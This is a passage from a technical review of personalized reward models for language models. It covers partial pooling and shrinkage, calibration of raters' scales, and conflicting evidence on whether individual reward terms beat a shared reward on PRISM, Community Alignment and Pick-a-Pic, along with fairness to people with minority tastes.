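PEBS can change the predicted probability that someone will choose A over B. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two calibrated ratings, $\alpha(r_A - r_B)$, so the offset cancels and only the slope $\alpha$ can affect this probability. Raj reports that PEBS reduced the pairwise loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%, and attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. That explanation cannot be right if both responses in a pair receive the same person's offset.

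Differences in slopes are a more plausible cause. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, but Aisha chooses B. With the shared slope of 10, the calibrated ratings differ by 10 points. If that difference goes directly into the logistic function, the predicted probability that she chooses A is almost 1, and her choice of B adds 10.0 to the loss. With her pooled slope of 5.8, it adds only 5.8. When she chooses A, the loss is close to zero with either slope. Making a few wrong predictions less confident could therefore produce most of the improvement. This would fit Raj's finding that the typical pair hardly changed and that the gain came from a small number of difficult ones.

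### Training a model and adding up ratings

Calibration matters most when a developer uses the size of a reward as well as the order of responses. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the slope influences how far training moves the model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which responses training favours.

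Raj tested this by training a language model on PRISM with either the original rewards or PEBS-corrected ones. Performance collapsed with the original rewards once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, but held up with the corrected rewards. A separate judge also scored the model trained on corrected rewards 2.16 points higher. This is encouraging, but it is not clear that individual calibration caused the improvement, because applying one suitable slope to everybody's rewards might also have prevented the collapse.

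In a second experiment, Raj used corrected rewards to relabel which response in each pair was better, then trained new models on those labels with direct preference optimization. Pair accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs for a Mistral model. The correction is very unlikely to have caused these large gains. When the same person rates both responses in a pair, a positive slope and an offset don't change which one scores higher, so the original reward model would have produced the same labels. More likely, replacing people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's more consistent ones made the training data easier to learn from.

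Averaging ratings from different people also gives more weight to those who use more of the scale. Suppose Aisha and Ben now disagree about two responses. Aisha rates A at 60 and B at 40, while Ben rates A at 0 and B at 100. The average is 30 for A and 70 for B, so Ben's preference wins. Offsets don't affect this comparison because each person rated both responses, but they do matter when different people rate different things. In PRISM, the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 language models, so a model could get a higher average because more generous people happened to rate it. Kirk and colleagues used average ratings as one measure of how well a language model would serve a population, though they acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare across people than rankings.

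Adding up PEBS predictions would not solve this problem, because PEBS predicts the ratings people would actually give, including their different uses of the scale. To put people on a common scale, a developer would have to subtract each person's offset from their predicted rating and divide the result by their slope. Shrinkage is especially useful here because dividing by a slope close to zero would give that person an enormous influence on the total. After six ratings, Aisha's own slope of 4 has a standard error of about 10, so it could easily have come out that close to zero.

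Reversing the calculation also assumes that Ben's wide range of ratings is only a habit. If he cares more than Aisha does, giving them equal influence discards a difference that a developer might want to count. Questions with the same true answer for everyone can help separate habits of scale use from real differences in how much people care. When Benjamin and colleagues used such questions to adjust for scale use, and also allowed for random errors in people's answers, the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half.

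## Do individual reward terms predict people's choices better than a shared reward?

PEBS leaves nearly everyone's predicted choices unchanged, so predicting different choices for different people requires individual terms that can change how responses are ranked. Results from studies of whether such terms help conflict. Adding them to a shared reward did not measurably improve predictions on two large text datasets, but it raised pair accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points on a dataset of image choices.

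### Two tests of a person's own deviation

A personalized model can beat an ordinary reward model for reasons unrelated to personalization, such as better features or more suitable training data. The on/off test rules out these explanations by comparing the accuracy of a single fitted model on held-out choices with its individual deviations included and with all of them set to zero.

The stranger test instead replaces each person's deviation with that of another person chosen at random. If the deviations contain information about individuals, a person's own deviation should predict their choices better than a stranger's does.

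The stranger test can detect differences that the on/off test misses. In the earlier ratings example, the between-person variance was 100 and the noise variance was 400. Suppose each person has given one rating and the model does not shrink the deviations.

| Deviation used | Formula | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\tau^2$ | 100 |
| The person's own | $\sigma^2/n$ | 400 |
| A stranger's | $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$ | 600 |

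A person's own deviation contains information about that person, since using it gives an error 200 lower than using a stranger's. The on/off test would still make the deviations look worthless, because using them quadruples the error. With the right amount of shrinkage, using a person's own deviation lowers the error by $\omega\tau^2$, here from 100 to 80, and using a stranger's raises it by the same amount.

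Neither test works if the penalty has shrunk every deviation almost to zero, because the model then makes the same predictions in all three cases.

### No measurable gain on two text datasets

Eldagla and colleagues ran both tests with Reward Basis Decomposition, their model of a shared reward plus individual deviations. One of their datasets was Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released to help developers learn diverse preferences. Eldagla and colleagues used its English-language data from 200 annotators, with a median of 225 pairs each, or about 75 four-way choices.

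The pretrained reward model that supplied the features predicted 64.0% of held-out pairs correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition raised this by 3.0 points. Setting all the individual deviations to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. The whole improvement therefore came from the shared direction, which captured these annotators' average preferences. The difference in the stranger test was also about zero.

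The on/off result alone is weak evidence, because the tuning procedure had chosen the largest available penalty for the deviations and the fitted individual directions were all close to the shared one. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the test with nine penalties, from 0 to 16. Even with no penalty, the deviations changed accuracy by −0.12 points (standard deviation 0.24). This is more convincing, although training stopped when validation performance levelled off, which can also keep deviations small.

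A shortage of data does not seem to explain the result either. The deviations did not help the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

In another experiment, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts to 140 annotators, froze them, and estimated only a deviation for each of 60 new people. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained model.

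| Pairs from each new person | Accuracy with a deviation | Change from shared direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With the right amount of shrinkage, adding a deviation should not make predictions worse on average, even for someone with only five pairs. The slightly worse predictions suggest that the penalty was too weak for so few pairs. If Eldagla and colleagues fitted each new person separately with the method's averaged loss, the penalty would have had no more weight for people with few pairs than for people with many.

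The results for PRISM were similar. For its 1,029 participants, the shared direction correctly predicted 63.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained model. Individual terms gave no reliable benefit, and a person's own direction again predicted their choices about as well as a stranger's did.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

A result like this can mean that people's tastes hardly differ, or that the method cannot detect the differences. To check the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data and tried to recover them.

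Their first control used the 60 simulated users described earlier, who all judged the same responses. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction did 40 points better than another user's. But real annotators are much harder to predict than these simulated users, who never made mistakes. Eldagla and colleagues also made prediction easier by leaving out pairs that a user felt nearly indifferent about.

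The second control used the real response pairs from PRISM, but shifted the features so that two groups of people appeared to have opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per person, individual directions reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a shared direction. PRISM's small number of answers per person is therefore enough to reveal a strong division in tastes.

The planted division was very strong, however. The weakest one tested was half as large as the typical total difference between two responses' features. If that total were spread evenly over the 4,096 features, any one direction would account for 1/64 of it, and the weakest planted division would be about 32 times as large as that. Both controls also planted tastes that the features could represent by design, so they cannot show whether the features capture what real people disagree about.

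A rough calculation shows how much disagreement the Community Alignment result could hide. Suppose that the shared reward, individual tastes and noise all follow bell curves across comparisons. If a model explains a share $\rho^2$ of the total variation behind people's choices, its pair accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

The shared direction's accuracy of about 67% implies that it explains 26% of the variation. The table shows how many points of accuracy individual terms would add, depending on how much of the variation comes from individual taste and how well the model estimates that taste. With the right shrinkage, the share of individual taste that a model captures equals the average shrinkage weight, $\omega$.

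| Variation due to individual taste | Gain if $\omega$ = 0.1 | Gain if $\omega$ = 0.3 | Gain if $\omega$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |

The standard deviation across runs was 0.19 points, so the on/off test should have detected most of these gains but could easily have missed the smallest. Individual tastes could therefore account for 5% of the variation without making a visible difference if the model could estimate them only poorly, even though knowing them perfectly would add nearly two points.

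The null result is good evidence that this model could not usefully personalize predictions with these features and this amount of data, but much weaker evidence that people want the same things. Eldagla and colleagues, who tested only one set of features, make the same distinction.

### A formatting error behind an earlier success

An earlier paper, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), had apparently found large individual differences in PRISM. It modeled each person's reward as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. *LoRe* reported a pair accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward, even though people had supplied fewer than four examples each on average.

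Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code and found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation, in both the training and test data. Correcting this error lowered the method's held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pretrained reward model's.

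According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose's team said in private correspondence that the error had affected the published figures. But the error does not fully explain them. A shared reward could have used the same punctuation, yet its published accuracy was only 62.5%. The published 71.0% is also far below the 98% the faulty code produced.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second error, in which the code used an internal part of the language model instead of the pretrained reward direction. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs, 3.2 percentage points below the pretrained model. LoRe's loss has no term that pulls people's weights toward a population average, and LoRe memorized the training pairs at higher ranks.

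A separate comparison supports the lower figures. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on PRISM and on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators. The table shows each method's average accuracy over seen and new people. The researchers' own method, Meta Reward Modeling, starts everyone with the same weights on two reward functions and adjusts the weights in one step using each person's data.

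| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 68.8% |

The table's Meta Reward Modeling result is for the version built on the older of two pretrained reward models, which is also the one most of the other methods used. Using the newer model raised accuracy to 65.3% and 69.6%, but comparing those figures with the other methods' results would mix the effects of personalization and better features.

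Gains of half a point to a point are compatible with small individual differences. Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy for new people rose as those people supplied more examples, so part of the gain probably came from fitting individuals. However, their comparison with the shared reward changes the training procedure as well as adding individual weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

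### Large gains from simulated people

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) also describes each person by weights on a few shared reward functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a single shared reward and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat the shared reward by 10% to 15% on a measure of how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones. The separate models did badly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

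The theory of partial pooling predicts this pattern, but a language model made all the choices in that comparison. For one dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 simulated users by assigning each a pair of traits, such as preferring formal and concise answers. They asked GPT-4o to choose responses as someone with those traits would.

The other dataset, which they call PRISM, uses the PRISM participants' prompts and descriptions of themselves, but GPT-4o played the participants and made the choices. They simulated the choices because they needed many people to judge the same responses, which did not happen in the original data. They also selected controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen user.

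These choices make individual differences easy to find, because each simulated user follows a written description and the responses differ in ways the descriptions cover. The comparison shows that a model with shared structure can learn such differences from a few answers, but it isn't evidence of how much real people differ.

PReF learns its shared reward functions from everyone's data, but its penalty pulls a new user's weights toward zero rather than toward a population mean, so it also isn't quite partial pooling. With the weights at zero, it makes no predictions for someone who has answered no questions.

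Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers from Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices to teach the model their preferences, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized revision of it. They preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The experiment did not include revisions chosen by a shared reward, so some of the advantage may have come from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked.

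### Large gains from real people choosing images

The most serious challenge to the null result comes from real choices between images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people write a prompt and choose which of two generated images they prefer. Their experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people.

In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method called PAT on the choices of 631 of the most active people. They compressed 512 visual attributes, such as art style and colour palette, to 50 dimensions. A small network scores each image on these dimensions, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of the scores. This is a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model, fitted with a penalty on each person's deviation from the population average.

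Bai and colleagues held out 50 pairs per person and trained on the rest. The table shows pair accuracy across all 631 people. The scoring network stays fixed in one column and trains in alternation with the weights in the other.

| Weights | Network fixed | Network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| Individual, estimated after the population average | 74.0% | 76.7% |
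| Individual, estimated jointly with it | 74.7% | 77.1% |

Individual weights improved accuracy by about 8 points in both columns, so retraining the network does not explain the gain. Across groups of people with different numbers of training pairs, the improvement over shared weights ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points. Accuracy peaked at about 77.3% with a moderate pooling penalty and fell to 74.7% with a much stronger one. On Community Alignment, the penalty made no visible difference.

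Joint estimation added only 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 training pairs, 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, and nothing for those with 11 to 20. The version without joint estimation also uses partial pooling, since it first fits a population average and then pulls each person's weights toward it. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of fitting everything together. Bai and colleagues did not test weights fitted with no pooling, so these results don't show how much partial pooling itself helps.

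They also used the personalized rewards to generate new images. Given a profile of each person's past choices, GPT-5.5 chose these images over the unmodified generator's 63% of the time. General measures of image quality hardly changed, which suggests the method had not simply made better images overall. As in the PReF experiment, though, the comparison did not include images guided by a shared reward.

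### Why do the results differ?

PReF's gains are easy to reconcile with the null result because its users were simulated, but PAT's gains are harder to explain because they came from predicting real people's choices.

More data per person cannot be the main reason for PAT's success. PAT improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points even for people with 11 to 20 training pairs, while Reward Basis Decomposition found no gain for annotators with more than 200 pairs, or roughly 70 choices.

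Inconsistent answers reduce the possible gain from personalization, and PRISM participants sometimes gave very different ratings to nearly identical exchanges. It is unclear whether image choices are more consistent. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict app users' choices, they scored 68.0% on a measure that gave half credit for some ties, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Their errors could reflect the users' personal tastes, random choices, or ideas the users had left out of their prompts.

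**Features.** PAT's attributes came from a list meant to describe visual taste, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition used the internal features of a model trained to predict what people like in general, which may represent disagreements poorly. Within PAT, the exact choice of dimensions made little difference. Replacing the compression method lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and using 20 dimensions instead of 50 lowered it by 1.9. Testing readable text attributes, like those Movva and colleagues extracted, would show whether text models have been using the wrong kind of feature.

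Individual taste could be both stronger and more stable for images than for text. A person who likes vivid colours may want them in most pictures, while the length of answer a person wants depends on the question. This explanation seems plausible, but none of these studies applied the same method to images and text, so differences in method could also explain the difference in results.

PAT's test may also have been too easy. After each choice in the Pick-a-Pic app, the preferred image stays on screen and a new one replaces the rejected image. The dataset has about 16 comparisons per prompt, so one image can win many in a row.

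Suppose image A beats B, C and D. If the pairs A–B and A–D are in the training data and A–C is in the test data, a model can get A–C right by favouring whatever makes A distinctive, without learning anything about the person's taste in other pictures. Both shared and individual weights can benefit from this, but individual weights should benefit more because they have to fit only one person's prompts, rather than those of all 631 people at once.

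Kirstain and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiments by never using the same prompt in both the training and test data. Bai and colleagues took their test pairs from the original training data and do not mention keeping prompts separate. If they chose the pairs at random, then for someone with 65 pairs in groups of about 15 per prompt, around 99% of the test pairs would share a prompt with at least one training pair.

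Overlap would also help explain the large gain for people with 11 to 20 training pairs, which is surprising for a model with 50 weights per person. The 50 scores are probably correlated, so the model may need to learn fewer than 50 separate tastes, but so few pairs should still leave most of a person's taste uncertain. However, 11 to 20 pairs could be enough to learn which images won on four or five prompts.

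Holding out whole prompts for each person would show how much of PAT's gain remains on new prompts. Some of that remaining gain might still reflect subject matter instead of taste, because Pick-a-Pic users, like PRISM participants, judge only the outputs of their own prompts.

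## Whom does shrinkage toward the population serve badly?

Partial pooling lowers the average error across a population, but not the error for every person. It works worst for people whose tastes are far from the average and who have given few answers, because the model then relies heavily on data from a population they don't resemble.

### The cost of being unusual

If a person's true value differs from the population mean by $d$, their pooled estimate misses it by $(1-\omega)d$ on average. Noise in their own ratings adds to this, so their expected squared error is

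$$\omega^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1-\omega)^2 d^2$$

In the earlier ratings example, the mean was 60, and the standard deviation was 10 between people and 20 for the noise. Suppose Tomas's true value for long answers is 80, which is two between-person standard deviations above the mean.

| Ratings given | Average estimate for Tomas | Error, complete pooling | Error, no pooling | Error, partial pooling |
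|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 400 | 400 | 272 |
| 4 | 70 | 400 | 100 | 125 |
| 16 | 76 | 400 | 25 | 32 |

For Tomas, partial pooling always beats complete pooling. It beats no pooling after one rating, ties with it after two and does worse from then on. In general, partial pooling has a lower expected error than no pooling only for people whose $d^2$ is below $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. As ratings accumulate, the limit on $d$ approaches 1.4 population standard deviations, and about 16% of people in a bell curve are further from the mean than that. They lose little by then, because both methods are accurate.

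Partial pooling serves people closest to the population mean worse than complete pooling does. The shared estimate is already nearly right for them, and using their own ratings adds noise. With four ratings each, this applies to everyone within 0.58 standard deviations of the mean, or about 44% of people. The 28% of PRISM raters for whom PEBS did worse than a shared line may therefore have been mostly raters near the mean.

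With pairwise comparisons, the bias can give an estimate the wrong sign. In the earlier example, weights on long answers had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone two standard deviations below the mean has a weight of −0.58 and chooses the long answer only 36% of the time. With a half-weight count of 16, this person's estimate typically falls below zero only after about 12 comparisons that test length. Until then, a developer who relies on the estimate will usually give them the longer of two equally good answers.

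### Two camps with nobody in the middle

Shrinkage can also pull people toward a taste that nobody has. Suppose half the population has a weight of +2 on some feature and the other half has −2. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. A new user compares two responses that differ by one unit of the feature and chooses A, which has more of it.

People in the +2 camp make this choice 88% of the time and people in the −2 camp 12% of the time. The odds that the user belongs to the +2 camp are therefore about 7 to 1, and the user's expected weight is 2 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 1.5. Under a normal prior with the same mean and variance, the most likely taste is 0, and the posterior after the same answer peaks near 1.0.

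| Answers, all for A | Odds of the +2 camp | Estimate, two-camp prior | Peak, normal prior | Chance of A next, two-camp prior | Chance of A next, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87% | 78% |

Part of the gap between the estimates comes from comparing an average with a peak, since the averages under the normal prior are about 1.2 and 1.7. But the normal prior also gives weaker predictions. The gap narrows as answers accumulate. If someone chooses A nine times out of ten, the peak under the normal prior reaches 1.8.

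*Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) argues that assuming the wrong shape for the population distribution may not matter much. The example partly supports this, because the normal prior has the right mean and does little harm to people who have answered many questions.

Shrinkage causes more trouble when the camps are unequal in size. Suppose 90% of people have a weight of +2 on the feature and 10% have −2, so the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The table shows the estimates for someone in the smaller camp who keeps choosing B, the response with less of the feature.

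| Answers, all for B | Estimate, two-camp prior | Peak, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −0.3 |

With the two-camp prior, two answers are enough to conclude that this person probably dislikes the feature. With the normal prior, the estimate takes three answers to fall below zero, and even then it is far from −2.

### Priors that allow for unusual people

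When a population divides into camps, the most direct fix is to model it as a finite mixture of types. Shirali and colleagues group people into types partly because they consider it impractical to learn a separate reward for every individual from limited data. They also note that identifying the types requires further assumptions. Telling the types apart can also take several answers per person. More flexible population distributions didn't help with the small yogurt panel.

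Mixtures also make larger errors when they place someone in the wrong camp. In the 90:10 example, about one in seven of the people who choose B twice belong to the large camp and chose B by chance. The two-camp prior gives them an estimate of −1.4 too, while the normal prior would leave them near zero.

A prior with heavier tails suits populations with a few extreme people. Under a normal prior, the pull toward the mean grows in proportion to a person's distance from it. Under a t-distribution, which is also bell-shaped but places more people far from the centre, the pull weakens at large distances. The table compares the most probable values under each prior for someone who has given four ratings. Both priors have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the t-distribution has four degrees of freedom, so its tails are fairly heavy.

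| Average of own ratings | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 53 |
| 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 10 | 35 | 21 |

The t-distribution gives very unusual people an estimate closer to their own ratings, but it pulls moderately unusual people harder toward the mean. It also gives more weight to extreme ratings that are just careless. It doesn't help when people split into two equal camps, because everyone is then exactly one standard deviation from the mean.

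Another option is to let the prior mean depend on personal characteristics. This helps people who are typical of their group but hurts those who are not. Suppose Tomas's population consists of two equally large groups with means of 53 and 67, and the overall variance is still 100. After four ratings, his average estimate would be 71 if he belonged to the higher group and 62 if he belonged to the lower one, compared with 70 under a single mean. In the lower group, the prior mean is further from his true value, and his estimate also shrinks more strongly toward it because people within a group differ less than people in general.

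Dividing people into groups requires the analyst to choose which characteristics to use and where to split them. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2011) describes a method that makes both choices from the data. The method fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody and tests whether its parameters vary with each characteristic. If they vary with any of them, it splits the sample on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, at the point that most improves the fit. It repeats this within each part until it finds no more significant differences or the parts become too small.

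They tried the method on 192 people who judged the attractiveness of six finalists from the television show *Germany's Next Topmodel*, using all 15 pairs of photographs. They recruited equal numbers of people above and below the age of 30, but the method found the important division at 52. It then split the younger people by whether they had watched the season regularly, and split those who had not by gender. An analyst who compared only the two recruited age groups would have missed this pattern.

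The final groups had between 30 and 71 people. The method pools completely within each group, so someone with unusual tastes for their group would get the group's estimate. A hierarchical model within each group could fix this, but 30 people would give a rather imprecise estimate of the variance.

### HUMAINE's demographic levels

A hierarchical model can also include groups as a level between the individual and the population. The group's estimate is then itself partially pooled.

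HUMAINE, a project by the research recruitment company Prolific, uses this approach to rank language models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

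Petrova and colleagues give each language model $i$ a baseline skill, $\theta_i$, and adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j)$$

where $u_i$ is the sum of the three adjustments for model $i$. The probabilities of a win for $i$, a tie and a win for $j$ are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ controls how common ties are.

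For each characteristic, the model uses the data to estimate a parameter $\tau$, which controls how large that characteristic's adjustments can be. Prolific's *HUMAINE* page compares $\tau$ to a volume control.

The prior for $\tau$ is an exponential distribution with a mean of about 0.08, so the model initially assumes that groups differ very little. At that value, an adjustment of one standard deviation would raise the win rate in an evenly matched contest from 50% to only about 52%, excluding ties. The data can overcome this assumption because each of the 22 groups supplied at least 1,848 comparisons.

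Rankings varied most with age. A language model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

This approach requires personal information and enough people in every group. HUMAINE also has no term for the individual, so two people of the same age group, ethnicity and politics get identical predictions. This is reasonable for a public ranking, but a personalized reward model would also need an individual deviation, so that a person's estimate can differ from their group's.

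### When group information makes predictions worse

Adding group information can improve predictions overall while making them worse for some of the groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) showed this in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, where they trained two models to screen for sleep apnea, one with and one without the patient's sex and age group. The table shows each model's error rate on the training data. They report similar effects on test data.

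| Group | Without sex and age | With sex and age |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 20.4% | 19.4% |

A model can serve a group badly when it adds up separate effects for each characteristic. In an artificial example by Suriyakumar and colleagues, young men and old women all have a disease, while young women and old men do not. A model without group information predicts that nobody has it and is wrong about 50 of the 101 people. The best model with one effect for age and one for sex is wrong about 24, but those 24 are all the young women, for whom the simpler model was always right.

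HUMAINE also adds its adjustments together, so it could fail in the same way. If young Republicans liked a language model that other young people and other Republicans did not, the adjustments for age and politics could not represent this. An analyst could add an adjustment for each combination of characteristics and shrink these adjustments toward zero to limit the noise from combinations with few people.

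Suriyakumar and colleagues set two conditions for using group information in a model. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model without that information, and no group should get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another. On four of six clinical datasets, the standard method significantly violated at least one condition for at least one group. Fitting a separate model to each group sometimes helped but created new violations elsewhere, and no technique worked on every dataset. They therefore recommend checking each group and using the model without group information wherever it predicts better.

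These models did not use partial pooling. Shrinkage should reduce the harm from noise, but it would not correct a model that leaves out an important combination of characteristics.

### When the heaviest users set the average

The shrinkage formula assumes that how much feedback a person gives is unrelated to their taste. This assumption is doubtful for most products, because people who enjoy a system probably use and rate it more.

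Suppose 100 enthusiasts with an average true value of 80 give 100 ratings each, and 900 casual users with an average true value of 50 give one rating each. With the variances from Tomas's example, the estimates for casual users depend strongly on how we calculate the population mean.

| Method | Population mean | Average estimate for casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Count every person equally | 53 | 52 |
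| Use the hierarchical model's weights | 60 | 58 |
| Count every rating equally | 78 | 72 |

The usual reward model loss counts every comparison equally, so enthusiasts dominate it. A hierarchical model weights each person by $1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n)$ when estimating the population mean, so an enthusiast counts about five times as much as a casual user instead of 100 times. The mean still tilts toward enthusiasts, and casual users have too few ratings to correct for this in their own estimates.

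Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size, where a cluster is a set of related observations, such as one person's ratings. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) gives an example from cancer treatment, where sicker patients have more radiation therapy and therefore more measurements of its side effects. *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) warns that mixed-effects models, which include hierarchical models, give biased estimates of average treatment effects in such cases. It develops tests for the problem because the same models work very well when cluster size is unrelated to the outcome.

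*Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* is more reassuring. It re-examines earlier simulations and finds that the bias falls mainly on the intercept, the model's baseline level, while the estimated effects of other variables are off by around 5% at most. This may not help with reward models, because the baseline cancels out in pairwise comparisons. If the amount of feedback is related to anything, it is related to the taste weights the developer wants to estimate.

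A developer can check whether casual users' preferences differ from those of frequent users by including each user's number of answers in the prior mean. If the effect of that number is clearly different from zero, casual users should be pulled toward the average for casual users. HUMAINE addresses a related problem by recruiting similar numbers of people from each demographic group and weighting the results to match the census. This corrects for differences between those groups, but not for enthusiasts within a group answering more often. Neither method can reveal the tastes of people who never give feedback.

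### Does the majority overrule the minority?

One objection to partial pooling is that it is unfair to people with minority tastes. They get the majority's reward until they have supplied enough evidence against it, while the majority gets a suitable reward from the start. Raj adds that if people from underrepresented populations tend to give fewer ratings, PEBS will shrink their estimates most strongly toward the population.

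Partial pooling always gives Tomas lower error than complete pooling, but it beats a separate model only until his second rating. The usual defense of partial pooling is that the alternatives are worse, because a shared reward permanently imposes the majority's taste and a separate model for each person is too noisy. For Tomas, the objection to separate models no longer holds after his second rating.

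Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, where they compared several methods on eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate model captured them well. A model trained on all users, with a learned embedding (a list of numbers) for each, had the best average accuracy but only partly captured this user's preferences.

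Each simulated user supplied a lot of data, so proper partial pooling should have come close to the separate model. The embedding method instead balances its individual and shared objectives with a weight that stays fixed however much data a user supplies. Its partial failure may therefore be better evidence against fixed pooling than against shrinkage that adapts to the data.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy separately for majority and minority users on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. In DSP, it was three types of user, each making up 5% of the population. P-RLHF is another method that gives each user an embedding.

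| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| P-RLHF, then minority data only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

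On DSP, the shared reward model predicted minority users' preferences correctly less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Variational preference learning, which pulls each user toward a common prior, did no better. P-RLHF did far better, but still much worse for minority users than further training on their data alone. That further training made the model useless for the majority on DSP.

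Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, trains a specialized model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate whichever specialist suits each user. It improved accuracy for minorities without the loss to the DSP majority that came from giving minorities extra weight. However, training requires knowing each user's group, and a 16-point gap remained on Personal-LLM.

Some evidence from real people is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues divided PRISM users into groups with between 18 and 930 examples each and tested P-GenRM on every group. Accuracy was 65.2% with groups weighted equally and 65.3% with examples weighted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones. But P-GenRM formed these groups itself, and it could have put a person with rare tastes in a large group that didn't suit them.

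None of these methods sets the amount of pooling from an estimate of between-person variance, so their results test the objection only indirectly. The results show that a personalized model can be accurate on average and still give minority users nearly the same reward function as the majority.

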